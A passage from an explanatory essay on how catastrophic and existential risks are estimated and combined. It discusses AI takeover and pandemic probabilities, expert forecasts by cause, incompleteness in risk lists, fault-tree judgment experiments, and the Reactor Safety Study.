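If the two dangers are equally hard to remove, the takeover threat should be removed first, because that gains 57.2 points. Removing the pandemic threat gains only 3.5 points while the takeover threat remains. This is less than the 6.1% chance of the pandemic striking, because in some futures without the pandemic, the takeover happens later anyway. Once the takeover threat is gone, removing the pandemic threat gains 9.5 points. So if Ana's ban works, she should care more about pandemics than she did before.

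The effect is large only because the takeover in this example is so likely. If its probability were 0.2% a year, like the pandemic's, removing the pandemic risk would add 8.6 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the takeover risk in place and 9.5 points without it. The order in which the risks were addressed would then hardly matter.

Another reference entry, *Total existential risk*, describes comparing dangers by how much each contributes to the total, assuming all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. In the example, the pandemic's contribution could be 3.5, 6.1 or 9.5 points, depending on what "contribution" means and whether anyone has dealt with the takeover risk. The takeover also has to be final to crowd out the pandemic. People who survive one disaster can still be hit by the next, and might have fewer hospitals when it comes.

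### Shared causes

So far we have treated the takeover and the pandemic as independent, but real dangers often share causes. Ignoring timing, if each has a 10% chance of happening this century and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%.

Now suppose that both disasters depend on how careful governments are. There is a 20% chance that governments are careless, in which case each disaster has an independent 50% chance of happening. If governments are careful, neither can happen. Each disaster still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 15%, because the disasters are now more likely to happen together. Learning that the takeover will never happen would lower the pandemic's chance from 10% to 5.6%, because it makes careless governments less likely.

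A shared cause can also make two catastrophes less likely to happen together. Suppose there is an even chance that engineers learn to make AI do what its users want. If they fail, a takeover has a 20% chance and catastrophic misuse is impossible. If they succeed, these chances are reversed. Each disaster again has a 10% chance overall, but now they can't both happen, so the chance of at least one is 20%. Learning that there will be no takeover raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 10% to 11.1%, because it makes it more likely that the engineers succeeded.

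Some writers expect catastrophe if AGI doesn't do what people intend, and others expect it if AGI does, because some people would intend harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines current alignment techniques and concludes that the two risks trade off, since some influential techniques plausibly make AI easier to misuse.

Policies against different risks can also conflict. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes one such conflict. Some scenarios are a reason to restrict powerful models to governments and trusted companies, but the danger that a few people will gain too much power is a reason to spread access widely and to make laboratories and governments more open about how they use AI.

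### Forecasts by cause

Several forecasts give a number for each cause as well as a total, so it is possible to check whether the parts add up.

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are one philosopher's judgment, made in 2020, of the chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years. He gave 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and to human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 to a group of other human-made dangers that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopia. He gave 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and much less to natural causes.

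These estimates add up to 19.0%, or combine to 17.8% if the risks are independent. Ord's stated total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%, which is close enough, since he says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord mostly discusses an AI that seizes control, and mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into AI control without making clear whether the 1 in 10 for AI includes them. If it doesn't, the table has no row for them and the total is too low.

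A survey of AI safety and governance researchers, conducted in August 2020 and published in 2021, asked about AI alone. Of the 135 people invited, 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible:

- one hostile superintelligence taking over
- many AI systems seeking influence
- AI pursuing easily measured goals until people lose their say
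- a war that AI made worse
- deliberate misuse

The median answer for each of these scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of those respondents described had no public write-up.

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. Medians need not add up to 100%, because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three scenarios about misaligned AI, although the medians for those three add up to 37.5% at most. The sum of the averages, however, always equals the average of the respondents' totals. In this survey it was between 100% and 115%, so the scenarios probably overlapped a little. About 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Some may have found its premises weaker, but others may only have come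 to think that something else would happen first.

From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They debated in teams and could win money for accuracy and persuasiveness. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe here means more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

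| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other causes not due to humans | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The named causes account for most of the catastrophe total but less than half of the extinction total. The rest of the extinction total is not a reliable estimate of the risk superforecasters assign to dangers nobody listed, because part of it may come from adding medians and part from people rounding a small number up to 1%. The figures for pathogens also come from a separate survey after the tournament.

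The experts gave higher estimates. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary, reports their median as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. The AI specialists among them put the risk from AI at 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, perhaps because they saw shared causes or were pessimists. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In the institute's survey of the general public, people who answered in odds instead of percentages gave extinction estimates about a million times lower.

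Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated a 9.7% chance of a disaster due to AI by combining six answers that ranged from 1% to 40%. In their notes, one member estimated a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a million deaths is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, and 12 of those 40 percentage points come from futures without superintelligence, which Ana considers safe. The member included wars fought with AI and warned that the estimate overlaps with the group's estimate for war, so adding the two would count some wars twice.

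Overlap is a bigger problem in the largest recent study. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to lead to catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks, including 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 16.6% for competition between developers.

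Eighteen risks of 10% or more add up to at least 180%, so their sum can't be the chance that at least one occurs. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. But they are far from independent. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks". Competition does its harm by making other disasters more likely, so it isn't a separate kind of disaster. These experts' estimates imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5% and 100%.

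The study also has a low threshold for catastrophe, since financial losses above $100 billion are enough. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion. The study's percentages can't be compared with the tournament's, because the tournament defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

The newest figures use the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. If AI progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe drops to 2%.

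The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. So about five percentage points of risk come from causes other than AI in either scenario, though this is a rough estimate because it treats medians as if they were one person's answers.

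The experts disagreed about whether those five points are separate. Some who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in every pathway that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial by themselves.

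## Listing what can go wrong, and what lists leave out

Some of the forecasts above included a number for everything they didn't list, such as Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and the 20% for "other scenarios" in the 2020 survey of AI researchers. It isn't obvious what evidence could support such numbers. Two risk analysts who worked on nuclear power proposed a method in 1981.

### Risk as a set of triplets

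Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, began with the three questions that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still asks about risk. They wrote the answers as triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it does. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}.

Here is a made-up example for kitchen fires.

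| Scenario | Chance per year | Damage | Chance per year of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pan burns | 10% | $50 | 11.2% |
| The kitchen burns | 1% | $20,000 | 1.2% |
| The house burns down | 0.2% | $300,000 | 0.2% |

Plotting the last column against the damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They prefer it to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, which would reduce the table to $5 + $200 + $600, or $805 a year. By that measure, a 0.2% chance of losing the house is no worse than losing $600 every year for certain, though most homeowners would consider it worse.

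Kaplan and Garrick's definition makes risk depend on what the person making the list knows. They mention a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said, "Of course not," because his list of things that could go wrong left out the snake, which mattered more than anything on it.

### The objection that no list is complete

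As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a US government estimate of the danger from nuclear power plants, argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so every analysis is incomplete. The critics were worried only about the scenarios that nobody had thought of.

A finite list can cover infinitely many scenarios because its entries are categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every size. The list is incomplete when a scenario fits none of its categories, as with the snake.

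Kaplan and Garrick accept the objection but not the conclusion that we shouldn't build reactors. Any alternative, including doing nothing, also needs a risk analysis, and that analysis will have the same gap. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives two examples that support the point. People had long known that coal power kills miners, but they were slow to discover what its acid rain does to ecosystems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but gave people a false sense of security, so more of them built on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss ended up larger than before.

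The same argument applies to a ban on superintelligence. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with or without the ban, so the incompleteness of a list is not by itself a reason to choose either. But one list may be missing much more than the other. People have burned coal for centuries, so their list of its harms is probably closer to complete than their list for a machine that nobody has built. Kaplan and Garrick's reply doesn't address this more careful objection.

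Kaplan and Garrick do, however, offer a way to include the missing scenarios. The analyst adds a residual category, s_(N+1), for every scenario not already on the list, which makes the list exhaustive by definition. Kaplan and Garrick admit that this looks like a logical trick. They defend it because it replaces the emotional question "What about the things you have not thought of?" with a question about a probability, and there is always some evidence about that probability. For example, nothing in the category has happened yet, since the analysts would have listed it separately if it had.

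### Estimating what nobody has thought of

Kaplan and Garrick say that Bayes' theorem can turn this evidence into an estimate, but they don't work through an example. You start with a *prior*, which gives each possible accident rate a weight, and multiply each weight by the chance of seeing the evidence if that rate were true. The results, scaled to add up to 100%, are your revised beliefs.

Suppose that accidents from the residual category happen at an unknown steady rate of r per plant-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. The chance of seeing none in T plant-years is e^(−rT), the formula used earlier for a steady danger. A convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which gives each rate a weight proportional to

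r^(a−1) × e^(−br).

Its mean is a/b. Roughly speaking, someone who holds this prior is in the same position as someone who has seen *a* accidents in *b* plant-years. Multiplying by the chance of a clean record gives

r^(a−1) × e^(−(b+T)r),

which is the same distribution with b + T in place of b. The new mean is therefore a/(b + T).

People with almost no information often choose a = 0.5 (the shape parameter) and b = 0. After 2,000 plant-years without an accident from the residual category, the estimated rate is 0.5/2,000, or 1 in 4,000 per plant-year, which sounds reasonable for a mature industry.

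The public has been using chatbots like ChatGPT, which came out at the end of 2022, for about four years. If the technology has only those four years of experience behind it, the same sum gives 0.5/4, or a rate of unlisted disasters of 1 in 8 per year. That figure comes almost entirely from the choice of prior, not from evidence that the danger is so high, as a comparison with a second, more confident person shows. She starts with a = 0.5 and b = 1,000, so she already believes that the rate is about 1 in 2,000.

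| Experience without an unlisted accident | Estimate with almost no prior information | Estimate of the confident person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2,008 |
| 2,000 years | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 6,000 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 251 after four years and by a factor of 1.5 after 2,000 years. Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with the same total evidence must arrive at the same probability. A long record will at least bring their estimates close together, but four quiet years barely change either person's estimate.

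### A record that is always clean

A worse problem with the estimate of 1 in 4,000 is that unforeseen accidents don't raise it. Suppose the 2,000 plant-years had included three accidents that no analyst had listed beforehand, and analysts had added each one to the list afterward, as Kaplan and Garrick say they should. The residual category would still contain no accidents, so the estimate would still be 1 in 4,000, as it would after thirty such accidents.

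Evidence can change our beliefs about a rate only if it is more likely under some rates than others. If analysts remove each scenario from the residual category as soon as it happens, the category will always have a clean record, however often surprises occur. By Bayes' theorem, that record would leave the prior unchanged. The formula e^(−rT) is correct only if the analysts fixed the category's contents before the 2,000 years began.

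Kaplan and Garrick could reply that, given a clean record, each scenario still missing from the list is probably rare, because a frequent one would probably have occurred in 2,000 plant-years. This is true, but there may be a great many rare scenarios. Suppose there are 10,000 unlisted scenarios, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per plant-year. Together they produce an accident about once every 1,000 plant-years, so we should expect two in 2,000. Once the analysts have listed those two, 9,998 remain, and the risk from the residual category has hardly changed.

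The rate of past surprises is better evidence. With three surprises in 2,000 plant-years and the same prior, the estimate is (0.5 + 3)/2,000, or 1 in 571, which is seven times the estimate from the clean record. Analysts would need to keep dated copies of their lists to count surprises honestly, because after an accident they may be tempted to say that some vague entry had covered it.

The past rate of surprises can also overestimate the future rate if analysts have learned from earlier surprises and few are left, or underestimate it if engineers have just adopted a new design. Most surprises are small, so estimating the rate of catastrophes requires guessing how many small surprises there are for each large one. Human extinction can't be counted at all, because nobody would survive to record it.

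Another way around the problem is to count outcomes and ignore their causes. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. That figure includes failures from causes that no engineer had listed. If the probabilities on a builder's list of causes for a new dam added up to 1 in 10,000, the difference would suggest that the list was incomplete or that the builder had underestimated the causes on it. Slovic and colleagues say that engineers typically didn't calculate such probabilities for new dams, and they cite the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976. A congressional committee blamed the unwarranted confidence of engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction.

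The completeness objection persisted after Kaplan and Garrick answered it. In a keynote address 37 years later, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that "stands out over all others". For nuclear plants, he wanted broader and more detailed models that included sabotage, several reactors failing together, and recovery after an accident. He thought analysts already knew how to build these models but didn't because regulations didn't require it. Such models would leave less out of reactor studies. But he also noted that many global risks "lack direct human experience", and for those it is much harder to know what a more complete model would contain.

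### Dividing and collecting

One way to draw up the list is to divide all possible disasters with a yes-or-no question, such as "Did anybody intend this?" Every disaster then belongs to one of two categories. But the "no" category includes a chemical leak, a bridge collapse and a society that gradually hands its decisions to machines, so an engineer can't use it to decide what to test. Five yes-or-no questions produce 32 narrower categories, but a category defined as "unintended, sudden and worldwide" still doesn't name a cause.

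Dividing risks by whether someone intended the harm is also exhaustive only if that question always has a clear answer. If a company releases a model knowing that some buyers will probably use it to make weapons, people will disagree about whether the company intended the result.

The other way is to collect mechanisms from past accidents, experiments and imagination. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied a tree of this kind for a car that won't start. Its main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". The battery branch included lights left on and corroded terminals. The list is useful because a driver can check each of these, but the analyst has no rule for when to stop collecting.

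An "other" entry combines listing scenarios with dividing them by a yes-or-no question, "Is it on the list?" Every scenario is either on the list or not, so the entry makes the list exhaustive. But the entry is vague. It describes no mechanism, so it doesn't suggest a test or a safeguard.

Dividing scenarios into types can still help an analyst find gaps. If a collection of disasters contains no slow ones, either slow disasters are impossible or the analyst has overlooked them. Slovic and colleagues list several things that experts tend to overlook, including human error, slow and cumulative effects, people's responses to safety measures, and how a system works as a whole. The DC-10 airliner illustrates the last of these. It failed in several early flights because its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Checking a collection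 against such a list won't prove that it is complete, but is more likely to reveal a missing scenario than thinking about a category labelled "other".

### What a shorter list does to judgment

Even when a list has an "other" entry, people may not give it enough weight. In the 1978 experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch of the tree caused. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. Every tree had an entry for all other problems, and the researchers told the students that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

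If the pruning made no difference to the students' judgment, they would add the share of the missing branches to "other". Students who saw the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". Students who didn't see the first three should therefore have given "other" the sum, 46.8%, but they gave it 14%. Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test on car mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. The table uses the figures that Slovic and colleagues published in 1980.

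| Who judged | Branches missing from the tree | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "other", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which slightly understates the difference. There were few mechanics, but a later study found the same pattern. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still failed to adjust completely.

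The right-hand column shows what would have been consistent with the answers of people who saw the full tree. It doesn't show why cars really fail to start, and nobody compared either group's answers with garage records. The experiment shows that the same people's judgment would probably depend on which drawing they saw. A second study by the same team found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. For AI, this would mean that someone who has heard of only two kinds of catastrophe may underestimate the total risk, even if a third line is labeled "other".

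Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that their subjects had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but that none of the underestimation came from credibility. They were testing whether people trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes, and so assumed that anything left out was minor. That would have made the students' answers fairly reasonable, like the passengers' inference from the bus sign. The study varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and tested two other explanations by looking at which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories.

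The main explanation was availability, which means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Causes that aren't on the page are harder to think of. Ambiguous categories made the problem worse in some cases. If the tree had no ignition branch, for instance, a driver might put a dirty spark plug under "other engine problems", which would move some of the ignition share to a remaining branch even though the driver had made no mistake about cars.

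### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. As Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the theory, each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is

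P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory also assumes that a vague description usually gets less support than a list of its parts. "Homicide" gets no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", and often less.

As a made-up example, suppose a car has exactly one of four possible faults. The battery has a support of 4, and the fuel, ignition and starter have 2 each. If a driver considers all four separately, the battery's probability is 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. If the driver only compares "the battery" with "something else", and "something else" gets half the support of its three parts, the probability is 4/(4 + 3), or 57%. The same comparison gives each of the other faults a probability of 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. The four probabilities add up to 157%, although only one of the faults is present.

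In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 52 physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These add up to 164%, although only one of the outcomes can happen.

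In the same paper, 59 young doctors at Stanford read an identical description of a woman with abdominal pain. Half of them judged the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others had a list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The first group gave gastroenteritis 31%, and the second gave it 16%.

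The error also affects decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a head scan for a woman with fever and a headache. When the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students ordered the scan. When the notes also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% did.

When the only two possibilities were that the heart patient would survive his stay in hospital or die during it, separate groups of medical students gave average answers of 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So people don't simply overrate everything they judge, and their estimates add up to more than 100% only when one vague alternative covers several possibilities.

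A longer list doesn't always give a better estimate. Spelling out possibilities can remind people of something they had forgotten, which should help, but it can also just draw attention to one possibility, which may push an estimate too high. In the heart attack case, all four groups of physicians gave figures higher than those in the medical literature. Similarly, a survey that names fifteen AI catastrophes may get a higher total than one that names three, even if the respondents learn nothing from the extra names. Besides overlap, this could help explain why the averages in the 2020 survey of AI researchers added up to as much as 115%. Respondents may have overrated each scenario because it was named. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, instead of comparing one specific possibility with an unspecified "everything else".

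Koehler and colleagues refined this idea, suggesting that the stronger the case for the named possibility, the less weight people give to the unnamed ones. This may apply to Ana. In one experiment, 115 Stanford students and staff were told one course that a student had taken. They then judged how likely the student was to be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, one subject at a time. Only seven people gave estimates that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit all four majors, than when it was physics or French literature. If the same holds for disasters, a persuasive book about one scenario would make readers less likely to think through the alternatives. But the experiments used college majors and suspects in crime stories, so extending the idea to AI catastrophes is a guess.

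### Does hearing about one danger lower concern about others?

Many critics of extinction warnings have said that the warnings distract people. *Big bang, low bar* gives two examples from 2023. An editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The *Washington Post* quoted critics who complained of an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

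In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated the dangers and benefits of AI.

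In the first experiment, in February 2024, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if the critics were right.

The second experiment, in May, produced the strongest result for the critics. People who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and after they corrected for this the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In June they ran a third experiment with 4,800 people, more than in either earlier one. This time the headline readers' rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference too small to distinguish from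 zero. The rise in the capability ratings for immediate harms also shrank, to 0.12 points, and was no longer significant after correction.

In the experiments, the headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction without reliably changing their concern about immediate harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, overstates this as a clear increase in concern about those harms. It also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument and now says he was wrong. Narayanan had also worried that the extinction debate would weaken the groups that lobby governments about present harms. He says that since 2023 the two camps have often benefited from each other, although they generally don't want to work together.

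The experiments are a limited test of what happens in politics. Participants read five headlines once and could rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with a fixed budget has to choose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory and found that attention to immediate AI concerns had not fallen, and in some cases had grown. That is somewhat reassuring, but public interest in AI as a whole grew over the same years, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

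The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the simple story that individuals become distracted. But it reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It says the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open.

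Other research suggests that extinction warnings may affect most people too little to displace much concern about other risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that campaigns built around extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They compared how well messages work and did not test whether one worry displaces another.

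These results don't contradict the car experiments. Hoes and Gilardi's questionnaire named the immediate harms, so participants didn't have to think of them, whereas the mechanics and students misjudged causes that the page didn't mention. People who hear a lot about superintelligence might therefore stay just as worried about biased algorithms when a survey asks about them, but give too little thought to catastrophes that neither the headlines nor the survey mention. To test this, someone would have to show people the takeover scenario and then ask, as Fischhoff and colleagues did, how much of the danger belongs under "all other problems".

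## Nuclear reactors and nuclear war: how paths to disaster are listed

The Reactor Safety Study, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick were answering, was the first full attempt to list the ways a nuclear power plant could fail and estimate their total probability. Earlier attempts had gone badly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the study's document number, describes how General Electric hoped in 1953 to estimate the chance of disaster at the Hanford plutonium reactors in Washington State by tracing chains of small malfunctions. The company soon concluded that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure.

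In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, didn't believe the estimate. The contractor's method did not account well for failures that share a cause.

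### From a broken pipe to one number

The commission began the new study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains that reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. A reactor therefore still needs cooling after it shuts down. Rasmussen's team reasoned that a large release of radioactivity could happen only if the fuel melted, and that fuel melts only if cooling fails or the fuel produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

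This gave them a short list of ways an accident could start. In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes through a break in the pipes, pumps or valves. A transient is any disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, such as losing power from the grid. For each starting event, the team drew an event tree that branched on whether each safety system worked. They used fault trees to calculate the chance of failure at each branch from records of broken pumps, stuck valves, and operator and maintenance errors. This let them estimate how often a whole system would fail even if no such system had ever failed.

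Here is a made-up example with two paths to a meltdown. Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation, and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That path melts the core once in 100,000 years. Suppose also that transients happen ten times a year and that all cooling fails after one in 500,000 of them. That path melts the core once in 50,000 years. Adding the two rates gives one meltdown in about 33,000 years.

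Rasmussen's team screened thousands of such paths and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

Most meltdowns would not be catastrophes. The team examined 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census data, and concluded that the most likely meltdown would kill nobody outside the plant. The worst one it reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor per year. According to the study's executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite.

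That comparison depends on which deaths count. The summary's charts covered only people who died soon after the accident. By that measure, an accident with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people. But a separate table in the summary lists 170 cancer deaths a year for the same accident, a rate that would decline over a few decades. The accident would therefore look minor to someone who took "many people die quickly" as the top event, even though total deaths would be in the thousands.

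### How complete a list has to be

Rasmussen's team conceded that they couldn't prove they had considered every important accident sequence. They thought it unlikely that they had missed one big enough to change the total risk significantly, because they knew where the radioactivity was and what could melt the fuel.

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, asked seven reviewers to check the work. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called completeness in a mathematical sense "conceptually impossible". They cared instead about whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance "that only small contributions are omitted". They counted a contribution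 as significant if it changed the total risk by a factor of two or more.

Evidence can count against such a claim. Three years after the study came out, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled the total. Some of the reviewers concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One of them, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could apply the method to such a complex machine well enough to be confident that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

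That limit was weak. The largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the true rate were one in 300 per reactor per year, some 67 times the study's figure, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time. The study's much lower figure therefore depended on the trees.

The reviewers thought the method sound but criticized parts of the arithmetic. Rasmussen's team had said its probabilities might be five times too high or too low. The reviewers were certain that this range was too narrow, but they couldn't tell whether the central figure was too high or too low. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added only negligibly to the risk.

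Fires and earthquakes can break several things at once. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100, its probability is one in a million. But if the cables for all three systems run through one room, and a fire destroys that room once in 10,000 years, the accident is about 100 times more likely, because a single event can now cause all three failures. Rasmussen's team had found that earthquakes mattered little, partly because at least two safety systems would have to fail, but the team had underestimated how often they would fail together. Two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, started from different assumptions and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

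When the team didn't know to what extent failures shared a cause, they sometimes took a very low estimate and a very high one and used the square root of their product. As a made-up example, estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion would give 1 in 10 million. The lower estimate assumes that the failures are independent, so it should carry no weight when that is known to be false. The reviewers called one use of this method "most deplorable".

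In March 1975, after the study's draft came out but before the final version, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set the insulation alight. Bartel reports that the fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators improvised and shut the reactor down safely. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the study had not predicted the fire, because no reader would have come away thinking of fire as an important way for an accident to start.

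The final version included an appendix that gave such a fire a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. Part of the calculation concerned four relief valves that had stopped working after five and a half hours because their compressed air ran out. The appendix treated that time as random, which implied a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

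Sabotage was missing from the total for a different reason. Rasmussen's team considered it but left it out because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, and the reviewers agreed with that decision. The figure of 1 in 20,000 therefore covers only accidents. A reader who takes it as the chance of a meltdown from any cause implicitly assumes that the chance of successful sabotage is zero.

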